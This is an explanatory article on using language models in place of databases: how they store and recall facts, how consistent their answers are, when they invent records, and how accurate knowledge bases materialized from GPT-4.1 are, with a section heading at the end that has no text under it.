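# Using a language model in place of a database: how consistent its answers are and when it makes them up

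## What does it mean to use a language model in place of a database?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its training text includes encyclopedias, catalogues and much of the public web, so it can answer requests that people would otherwise send to a database, such as the birthplace of a poet, the members of a band, or a table of films with their dates and running times. Using a model in place of a database means treating such answers as records. They can look the same on the screen as database results, but the model generates each answer when asked instead of retrieving an existing record.

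### Records, queries and guarantees

A record is one entry made of fields, such as a film's title, director, year and running time. The usual way of arranging records goes back to 1970, when Codd's *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* described data as a collection of relations. In practice, a relation is a table in which each row is one record, no two rows are identical, and the order of the rows doesn't matter. A column whose values differ in every row can serve as the primary key. Codd's example is a part number, since many parts may share a colour but no two share a number. Some stores, called knowledge bases, break facts further into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence).

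A database query specifies conditions, and the database returns the rows that meet them. The *Introduction* to indexes in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, gives the example of a request for the row with a given identifier. Without an index, the system reads the whole table row by row to find the matches. An index, a separate structure much like the one at the back of a book, lets the system find them by going only a few levels down a search tree. The index makes the query faster but doesn't change its answer.

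People who use databases rely on a few properties. The same query on the same data returns the same rows, though perhaps in a different order. PostgreSQL's *Sorting Rows* says the order is unspecified unless the query includes a sort. Every row is there because a person or a program inserted it. A query that matches nothing returns zero rows, which is an ordinary result, not an error. Each row has a key that identifies it, so a reader who doubts a value can look up the record and, if the system logs changes, find out who entered the value and when.

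The rows in a database can still be false. If a typist enters the wrong year, the database will return that year. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a system that delivers the first 100 rows of a result and reports an exact total of 343. The system can certify "343 accounts" but not "no account in Ohio", because it did not deliver the other 243 rows. This reasoning can certify only claims about the database, not claims about the world. Likewise, an empty result in a search for a film means only that the table lists no such film. Concluding that no such film exists requires assuming that the table is complete, which logicians call the closed-world assumption.

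### A distribution over the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write as

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \dots, w_1).$$

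To get each factor, a neural network turns the preceding tokens into one score $z_i$ per vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns during training. They ordinarily stay fixed while the model answers. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever information it can produce from its parameters alone, without documents or tools.

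The software builds an answer by picking a token from the distribution, appending it to the text and running the network again. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities, which the temperature $T$ adjusts. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature favours the likely tokens more strongly, and at $T = 0$, by convention, the software always picks the most likely token.

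Petroni and colleagues published some of the distributions produced by BERT-large, a 2018 model. BERT fills a gap in a sentence instead of continuing it, but it also ranks its vocabulary with softmax. For the gap in "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", its log probabilities convert to about 17% each for Rome and Florence, 15% for Naples, 9% for Milan and 8% for Bologna. Rome is about twice as likely as Bologna at temperature 1 and four times as likely at temperature 0.5. Conti was born in Florence, but Rome ranks first, although the two cities' log probabilities are the same to one decimal place. A system that always took the top word would therefore output the same wrong answer, "Rome", every time.

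The prompt is the text that a user supplies, and every later token in the formula depends on its tokens. A condition in the prompt, such as "made in the 1950s", therefore shifts the scores and usually narrows the distribution, often very sharply, whereas a database filters stored rows by testing whether each one meets the condition. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because an exponential is never zero, so no wording of the prompt can rule out a false continuation. Many systems remove the least likely tokens before sampling, whether or not those tokens would make the answer false.

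All of this describes a model working closed-book, meaning it answers without search, retrieval or supplied text. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, took the term from exams in which students must memorise the material beforehand and may not look anything up. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, call the same condition "parameter-only" and recommend testing it separately from offline and online retrieval, because a score that mixes them doesn't show whether the model had stored the information or was given it.

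### One request through both systems

Take a request for the films that Akira Kurosawa directed in the 1950s and that run longer than two hours. A small database might hold these rows:

| Title | Director | Year | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashomon | Akira Kurosawa | 1950 | 88 |
| Ikiru | Akira Kurosawa | 1952 | 143 |
| Seven Samurai | Akira Kurosawa | 1954 | 207 |
| Throne of Blood | Akira Kurosawa | 1957 | 110 |
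| Red Beard | Akira Kurosawa | 1965 | 185 |

In the query language SQL the request reads:

`SELECT title FROM films WHERE director = 'Akira Kurosawa' AND year BETWEEN 1950 AND 1959 AND minutes > 120;`

The system finds Kurosawa's rows, using an index if there is one, and checks the running time and year in each. *Rashomon* and *Throne of Blood* are too short and *Red Beard* is too late, which leaves *Ikiru* and *Seven Samurai*. Kurosawa's *The Idiot* (1951), at 166 minutes, also qualifies, but the answer omits it because nobody entered it in this table. If the user raises the minimum running time to four hours, the result is empty.

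When a closed-book model is given the same request in words, the director's name, the decade and the length all raise the probability of certain titles. *Seven Samurai* will very likely appear, and *The Idiot* may well appear too, which would make the answer better than the small table's. But the model's answers aren't reliably repeatable. It has no fixed set of rows to select from, and at any temperature above zero a second run can produce a different list. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but Zhang still lists nondeterministic computation and changes between model versions among the causes of irreproducible results.

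The model then writes a title token by token, rather than retrieving a row that someone inserted. For a famous director, the most likely continuations form the titles of real films, because the training text repeats them so often. But titles of films that were never made also have some probability, and no step checks the finished title against a list of real films.

A database filter selects among stored values, whereas a language model generates values with the condition already in its prompt, so the condition can influence them. The running time shows this most clearly. The database reads 88 in the row for *Rashomon* and rejects the row. The model generates a number after the title, and a prompt that asks for long films can push that number up. A line giving *Rashomon* 128 minutes would appear to satisfy the request.

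With the limit at four hours, a good model may reply "there are none", but it may instead give a plausible list of titles, since both are possible continuations. A database always returns an empty result when every row fails the test.

Finally, suppose a reader doubts that *Ikiru* runs 143 minutes. In a database, the reader can use the key to find the row the figure came from, but a model's answer has no such row. *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) says that the assertions a reader takes from generated text "are not addressable objects". The reader can ask for a source, but a closed-book model generates the source in the same way as the running time.

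### Where the idea came from

The idea of querying a language model for facts took shape in 2019, when Petroni and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and University College London asked whether a model trained only on raw text could be used instead of a knowledge base. Their motive was practical, because building a knowledge base from text required a chain of components to find names, match them to entities and extract relations, many of which needed hand-labelled data and a fixed schema. They turned each triple, such as (Dante, born in, Florence), into a sentence with a gap, "Dante was born in ___", and checked how high the model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. The answer had to be a single token.

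On 41 relations from the public knowledge base Wikidata, BERT-large ranked the correct word first 32.3% of the time on average. A system built to extract facts from text scored 33.8%, even though the researchers gave it sentences known to express the facts and generous help in matching names. The closeness of these scores supported the idea of using a language model in place of a database. However, a baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the relation's most common answers scored 22.0%. BERT-large did best on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with capitals (74.5%), and worst where many subjects pair with many objects (24.3%). On those many-to-many relations, the baseline scored only about two points lower.

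The paper's headline comparison used 305 quiz-style questions, which the team rewrote as fill-in-the-blank sentences. BERT-large had the right word among its top ten guesses for 57.1% of them ("precision at 10"), against 63.5% for a supervised system. The introduction describes that system as a knowledge base built by relation extraction, but the results section identifies it as DrQA, a program that retrieves Wikipedia articles and extracts answers from them. A database field holds only one value, and on the first guess alone BERT-large scored 17.4% against DrQA's 37.5%. BERT-large's wrong answers were usually the right type of thing. Asked who develops the Java toolkit JDK, it ranked IBM, Intel and Microsoft highest, but the answer was Oracle.

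A year later, Roberts and colleagues at Google tested ordinary questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences. They took T5, a model that maps text to text, and trained it further on question-answer pairs without the supporting documents. At test time it saw only the question, and the software took the most likely token at each step. On the test set of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the score rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion. Extra training on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out raised that to 60.5%. The largest models matched or beat many systems that looked answers up, though not the best of them on every test. The automatic scoring was also too strict. When the team read 150 answers it had marked wrong, only 62% were really wrong. The rest were differently worded, correct but missing from the answer key, or replies to questions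 that couldn't be answered without more context.

The same paper acknowledged how such a model differs from a database. The model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure" and doesn't indicate where an answer came from. Training doesn't guarantee that the model will learn a particular fact, and there is no direct way to correct or delete a fact afterwards.

Researchers have since moved from asking models for a single missing word to asking for whole entries, and *REAP* (2026) still aims to build knowledge bases from a model's closed-book answers. Other researchers have returned to storing facts outside the model. In *KARLA* (2026), the model queries a knowledge base as it writes, so people can update facts without retraining the model and trace them to their entries.

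### Two senses of hallucination

Suppose a model wrongly gives *Ikiru* a running time of 134 minutes. It may have learned the mistake from several pages in its training text, or nothing in that text may support the figure. The record is false either way, but researchers disagree about whether both cases are hallucinations.

In everyday use, a hallucination is a false statement by a model. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which presents a taxonomy and a benchmark, uses the word more narrowly, for output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to. Output is an extrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data and the user's input neither supports nor refutes it. It is an intrinsic hallucination if it is inconsistent with the input. *HalluLens* treats whether a statement is true of the world as a separate matter, called factuality.

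Their examples show how much the two senses can differ. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but it agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination. Asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, a model praises its unique collections, which is an extrinsic hallucination. In another case, the user supplies a document in which the 2024 games were held on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document, so by this definition it is an intrinsic hallucination.

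*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Feng, 2025) does not accept this separation. It combines the competing definitions by defining hallucination as an inaccurate model of a reference world, where the inaccuracy is visible to the user. The evaluator must declare what counts as the reference world, such as a knowledge base or a source document. For someone who wants records, the reference is nearly always the actual world, and a stale running time is as harmful as an invented one. The narrower sense of hallucination is also hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data; Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in. It is still useful because invented and out-of-date answers need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will not invent a bookstore, but declining adds no knowledge, so correcting an out-of-date answer requires newer documents.

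A database can also make the Tokyo error if nobody has updated its table since 2023. But it would not return an answer like Storyhouse, because a query for a shop that nobody entered returns zero rows.

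## How does a model store a fact and recall it?

Facts enter a language model without anyone inserting them. During training, software runs the network over a stretch of text and compares its prediction at each step with the token that actually comes next. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. For the scores $z_i$ that go into softmax at temperature 1, the slope of the loss is

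$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for all the others. Suppose the text reads "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence" and the network gives Florence and Rome 17% each. The slope is −0.83 for Florence and +0.17 for Rome, so training pushes the score for Florence up hard and the score for Rome down gently. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to these scores, and the software shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The next time the same name and "was born in" appear together, Florence is a little more likely.

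Each training step makes a small change to weights that the network also uses for other sentences. Repeating a fact in the training text strengthens the association, and training on other text can weaken it. Since the model has no database field that holds the fact, researchers have had to locate it by experiment.

### Where in the network the fact sits

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which are stacks of layers. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, its hidden state, and each layer updates that state in two ways. Attention brings in information from other tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's state separately, and in its simplest form it computes

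$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i .$$

The layer compares the hidden state $x$ with each pattern $k_i$, uses the function $\sigma$ to suppress weak matches, and adds $v_i$ when $k_i$ matches. This works like an approximate lookup of values by key. In the idealised case that *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes, the network first builds one combined feature for the person at the token "Jordan", and an MLP then adds associated facts such as "plays basketball". *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers read or edited facts in MLP layers, and describes them as strong evidence that facts are stored there.

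Much of that evidence comes from causal tracing. Researchers run a prompt normally, then run it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which lowers the probability of the right answer. They then copy hidden states from the clean run into the noisy one and measure how much of that probability returns. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) applied the method to 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and copying back a single hidden state, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, restored 8.7 of those points.

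Later work has complicated the idea that each fact has a specific location in the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports surprising differences between where tracing locates a fact and where editing changes it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but found that Qwen models rely more on attention. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title. The middle-layer MLPs are probably an important store of facts in many models, but nobody can read a fact directly from a particular place in the weights.

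### One wording or several

When a commercial model gives someone's birthplace correctly, it may have learned it from a biography, or its training text may have contained that very question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ruled out this ambiguity by inventing 100,000 people. Each had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, all chosen at random except the city of work, which depended on the employer. A six-sentence biography of each person stated these facts. One began, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

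The researchers trained small models from scratch on a set of people's biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of those people. They tested the models with questions about the other half. The models had seen no questions about these people before, so they could pass only by using facts from the biographies.

| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about the other half |
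|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings per person, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The models trained on one biography per person had memorised the text. Given a biography up to a fact, they predicted the fact's first token with over 99% accuracy. But they answered few questions correctly, and most of those were about birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes over the data, did no better.

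To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each fact from the hidden states as the model read a biography. With one biography per person, the employer probe was about 2% accurate until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding text (the date, the city, the university and the major) instead of to the person. In database terms, that text was the key, and a question that gives only the name doesn't contain it. With five shuffled wordings per person, the probes found nearly every fact as soon as the name had appeared.

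Including the questions for half of the people in the original training text also raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even when each person had only one biography. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy rose for the rest too. The web describes celebrities in many different ways, which may be one reason why real models can answer questions about people it describes only once or twice.

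### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) followed up in *Physics of Language Models* by measuring, in bits, how much a model can store. Picking one of $D$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 D$ bits, so a birth date drawn from 200 years, each with 12 months of 28 days, takes 16.0 bits, and one of 300 universities takes 8.2. Adding the birth city, major, employer and pronoun brings the total to 47.6 bits per invented person. The city of work adds no bits because the employer determines it.

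A model that gives the right value only some probability earns only part of those bits. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the capacity ratio is

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\!\left(N_0/e^{p_1}\right) + N\log_2\!\left(S_0/e^{p_2}\right)}{P}.$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of facts, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's losses on the names and on the facts. A model that always gives the right facts has $p_2 = 0$ and counts as storing all 47.6 bits per person.

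Across models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, the ratio peaked at about 2 bits per parameter and never passed 2.3. Reaching 2 bits took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, in any wording. With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not lower the ratio, but rounding them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7. Models with no MLP layers still reached about 2 bits at 1,000 exposures, though they lost over a third of their capacity at 100. So attention can store facts too, which is consistent with the untidy results from tracing.

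At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. If six facts about a person take 47.6 bits, ignoring the bits needed for names, that is enough for about 340 million people, or 2 billion triples. Those facts take only about 8 bits each. A triple whose object could be any of ten million entities would take about 23 bits, so the model would hold roughly 690 million of them. If each triple appeared only 100 times in training, it would hold about 340 million.

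Real models will fall well short of this, because little of their training text is so useful. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on seven junk tokens for every useful one, its capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if it saw each fact 100 times. Putting a special token, similar to a web domain name, before the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. Estimates of how many parameters a model needs to store real knowledge vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion could hold more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

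Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher constant, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. They counted the memorised part of a string as 704 bits minus the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions. The total memorised across all strings rose with the amount of data and then levelled off.

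The two constants measure different things. Random strings have no grammar or sentence patterns to learn, so a model can use its whole capacity to store them, and every stored bit counts whether or not a question could retrieve it. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and facts, in models that also had to learn English sentences, and checked that questions could retrieve the facts. Their figure of 2 bits per parameter is therefore the better guide for someone who wants to look up records. The constant also depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter when small transformers memorised random labels.

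On either estimate, a model can't store all of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about a two-thousandth of that text. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. After that, they retained less about each passage and relied more on patterns shared by many passages.

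### Rare facts

How often a fact appears in the training text affects how well a model recalls it, because each appearance nudges the weights once, training on other text changes the same weights, and a frequent fact usually appears in many wordings. Most facts don't appear often. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo 2, a model with public training data. Even among countries, a few names, such as the United States and France, appear far more often than most others. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that only 0.3% of Wikipedia entities are in the most frequently linked group.

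*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. Accuracy rose with that count in models of up to 176 billion parameters, and further experiments showed that the link was causal. The paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about rarely mentioned facts well. The counts are approximate, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. *NanoKnow* (2026) found the same pattern in nanochat, a small recent model. When nanochat answered without supporting text, it was more than twice as accurate on the most frequent answers in its training text as on the rarest. Frequency mattered less when the model received relevant text with the question.

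For larger models, the best recent evidence suggests that the difficulty has moved from storing facts to recalling them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To separate storage from recall, it counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original article up to the point where the fact appears. It counted the fact as recalled if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two that followed the article's order and two that reversed it.

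Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. When it answered directly, without first writing out any reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. So these models have stored most rare facts but have difficulty recalling them. The encoding test is generous because it supplies a hundred or so words of the original article, which give strong hints, although the researchers removed facts that seemed guessable. The facts also came only from Wikipedia, so the results don't show how well models store or recall facts from sources such as a parish register or a small firm's price list, which may never have been in the training text.

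### Asking from the other end

A database can search a table by any column, so if a row lists Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, a query can start from either name. Language models often answer in only one direction, a failure known as the reversal curse. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of a model that is trained on the name of Cruise's mother but often can't identify Pfeiffer's son.

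The reversal curse is usually summarized as a model trained on "A is B" failing at "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it more exactly. The training text gives a triple $(A, R, B)$, and the test asks for $A$, given $B$ and the inverse relation $R^{-1}$. For example, if the training text gives Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the test asks for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The relation has to be inverted because swapping only the names gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's mother is Tom Cruise", which is false.

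The cause is probably left-to-right training. When the text reads "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the loss on her name teaches the network to produce it after his, but nothing in the sentence teaches it to produce his name after hers. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this on artificial data and found that the models had learned what the inverse relations meant, but word order held them back. When the training text gave facts in both orders, the models were almost equally accurate in both directions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data in another way and raised a 1-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversed questions.

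The reversal curse is now much weaker in larger models, but it hasn't disappeared. Calderon and colleagues found that, among facts GPT-5 had encoded, it answered 82.9% of forward questions and 74% of reversed ones without reasoning first. Letting it reason shrank the gap from 9 points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. But when the questions were multiple-choice, reversed ones were no harder than forward ones, and for nine models they were easier. The reverse link seems to exist, but it is too weak for the model to recall the right name without seeing it among the options. For the same reason, a knowledge base generated from a model can list a marriage under one spouse but not the other.

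### Facts a model holds but does not state

Rare facts and reversed questions both suggest that models store more than they put into their answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines this hidden knowledge formally. It collects many candidate answers to a question and pairs every correct one with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which a given scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. The model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states does better than every score based on its output probabilities.

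The study asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58, and the model Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. When correct and incorrect answers were paired, the model's output probabilities ranked the correct one higher in only three of eight pairs. A probe that read the model's hidden states ranked all eight pairs correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first, although the model never gave that answer in the 1,000 samples.

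Averaged over the three models, the probes found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on outputs, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in any of its samples, which makes much of this knowledge useless in practice. Using the probe to choose among the samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but it would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

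A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may detect that a question is easy rather than that the model knows the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by about 3 points at most over features of the prompt, such as its topic and difficulty category. Gekhman and colleagues ran a different test, which holds difficulty constant by comparing answers to the same question. But the 2026 result counts against the broader idea that a model's internal states reliably indicate whether an answer is true.

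Instead of using probes, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. When the answer was at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy. Some of the gain must come from the hint itself, because the first token narrows the possible answers. But the models could also answer most of the corrected questions without a hint by reasoning at length. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share that the first token corrected was about the same across model sizes, except among the weakest models.

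Results from larger models are consistent with this. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when answering directly. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11–12%. In the models built for reasoning, it corrected 40–65% of the failures on encoded facts but at most 20% of those on facts that were not encoded, so it mostly helped the models recall what they had already encoded.

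Reasoning can help a model recall a simple fact, such as a birthplace, even though there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found two reasons for this. The extra tokens give the network more steps of computation before it answers, and writing down related facts makes the right answer more likely to follow. But the model generates those related facts in the same way as everything else, so it can make them up, and when it made up some of them, its final answers were more often wrong.

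## How accurate are generated records when checked against real ones?

Measuring the accuracy of a model's records requires a large collection of them, and how researchers collect them affects the result. Most tests use a fixed list of questions with known answers, like the quiz questions that Roberts and colleagues gave to T5. Such a list covers only the facts its writers thought to ask about, a limitation that researchers call availability bias. In materialization, which avoids this bias, researchers prompt a model repeatedly, use each answer to determine the next question, and store the answers as an explicit knowledge base. They can then check random samples against the web or Wikidata.

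### How materialization works

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, developed the idea with GPT-3. Starting from an entity such as Alan Turing, they asked the model which relations applied to him, then asked for the objects of each relation separately, with "Don't know" as a permitted answer. Between 82% and 92% of the resulting triples were correct, but the method needed many prompts per entity. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, asked for all the facts about an entity in one prompt, which made it affordable to cover millions of entities. They named the result GPTKB. Their procedure works as follows:

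1. The researchers pick a seed entity. They chose Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who described a system of linked documents in 1945.
2. Software asks the model for every fact it has about the entity, as triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 triples or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and asks for an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject.
3. The model sorts the objects into named entities and plain values. In (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT), the object is an entity, whereas a birth date is a plain value.
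4. Each new entity joins a queue and becomes the subject of its own prompt. The process repeats layer by layer, reaching MIT after one step, Alan Turing after two and Kyoto after three.
5. Software merges duplicates, such as the relations "isA" and "instanceOf".

The choice of seed hardly matters, because general knowledge is so densely linked that most starting points soon lead to the same places.

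For the merging step, software turns each relation's name into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the most similar name among the more frequent relations and merges the two if their similarity exceeds a threshold:

$$\tau(r) = 1.4 \times \frac{\log f(r)}{\log f_{\max}}, \quad \text{kept between } 0.75 \text{ and } 0.95.$$

Here $f(r)$ is the number of times the relation occurs and $f_{\max}$ is the count for the most common relation. Rare names have a lower threshold, so they merge more readily. Merging reduced the number of relation names in the first GPTKB from 788,000 to 567,000.

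Materialization turns up facts that nobody planned to test, because the model's own answers determine what it is asked next. The first GPTKB contained 84,000 triples about art styles and 24,000 about people's hobbies, relations that Wikidata lacks. Asking a model to describe its own knowledge is no substitute for this process. When researchers asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, it gave no useful number, but a later version of GPTKB contains records for 1.2 million. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) point out in *GPTKB Studio* that a materialized knowledge base gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, because a different prompt could bring out other facts.

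### A hundred million triples from GPT-4.1

In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models available in summer 2025. The run took 18 days and cost $14,136. It went ten layers deep and collected 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities.

In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 triples and 100 entities from each layer except the seed's own, which they checked in full. For each triple, software searched the web for the subject and object together and passed the top five snippets to another model, Llama 3.1 70B, which labelled the triple true, plausible or false. For each entity, the software searched for the name alone.

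By this measure, 75% of the triples were true and 80.5% were true or plausible, so about one in five was false. Hu and colleagues had got nearly the same result with the same kind of check on 1,000 random triples. When they checked 100 triples by hand, 75% were again true but only 14% were false. They could not decide about the other 11%, mostly because part of the triple made no sense. At 75% accuracy, each true triple cost about $0.0002, compared with an estimated $2 to $6 per triple for knowledge bases built by hand.

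The differences between domains were modest:

| Subject of the triple | True | False | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 75.7% | 17.5% | 6.8% |
| People | 74.2% | 19.3% | 6.5% |
| Politics | 72.7% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Organizations | 72.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| Science | 70.6% | 23.8% | 5.6% |
| Business | 68.9% | 23.0% | 8.1% |
| Sports | 67.5% | 24.1% | 8.4% |

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low scores for business and sports to numbers and to facts that change over time. They suggest that the high error rate for politics reflects polarized political debate. Chance may be a simpler explanation, since a sample of only 11 triples, 8 true and 3 false, would give exactly those percentages.

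Accuracy did not fall in the deeper layers, although the entities there were more obscure. The share of sampled entities that appeared in Wikidata fell with depth and averaged 43% per layer. With 100 triples per layer, a ten-point difference between two layers could easily be due to chance, so the audit rules out a large drop in accuracy but not a modest one.

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, gave the GPTKB materialization prompt to models and compared the triples with Wikipedia and other web pages. GPT-5.4 supplied 24% of the sources' facts about the least popular entities and 39% of those about the most popular. The sources supported 74% to 80% of its triples across all levels of popularity. A materialization prompt doesn't ask for any particular fact, so a model can leave out what it recalls poorly. This may be why GPT-5.4's accuracy stayed steady even though models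 recall facts about obscure subjects less often. DeepSeek V3.2 also supplied fewer facts about obscure entities, but it was less accurate on them too, at 51% against 63% for popular ones.

A user who wants complete records needs to know a model's coverage as well as its accuracy, because an accurate model can still leave out most of the facts. In the main test of 20 models, GPT-5 Nano was the most accurate, with 92.8% of its triples supported, but it supplied only 8.9% of the facts in the sources. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the most, 34.9%, but only 64.0% of its triples were supported. High coverage was hard to achieve because the sources contained about 110 facts per entity, some of them noisy or off-topic.

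### What goes wrong in a false triple

Ghosh and colleagues checked random triples from v1.5 by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct, to see what kinds of error it contains. In 32 of them, the subject was real but the object was wrong, usually one related to the right answer. One triple listed William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. He had represented Ohio in Congress, but for the 17th district. Such errors are hard to spot in a table because the wrong value is of the right type and often has a real connection to the subject.

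Another nine triples had a doubtful subject, which either did not exist or was too obscure or ambiguous to identify. One was "John Stewart (British Army officer, died 1811)". The last nine had a doubtful relation. In one, the television series *Connections* "has method" tt0078588, which is the programme's identifier in the film database IMDb. The model may have stated this fact correctly, since Ghosh and colleagues think most of these errors arose when software merged relations with similar names. With only 50 cases, the proportions are rough, but wrong objects are clearly the main problem.

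### GPTKB 2.0

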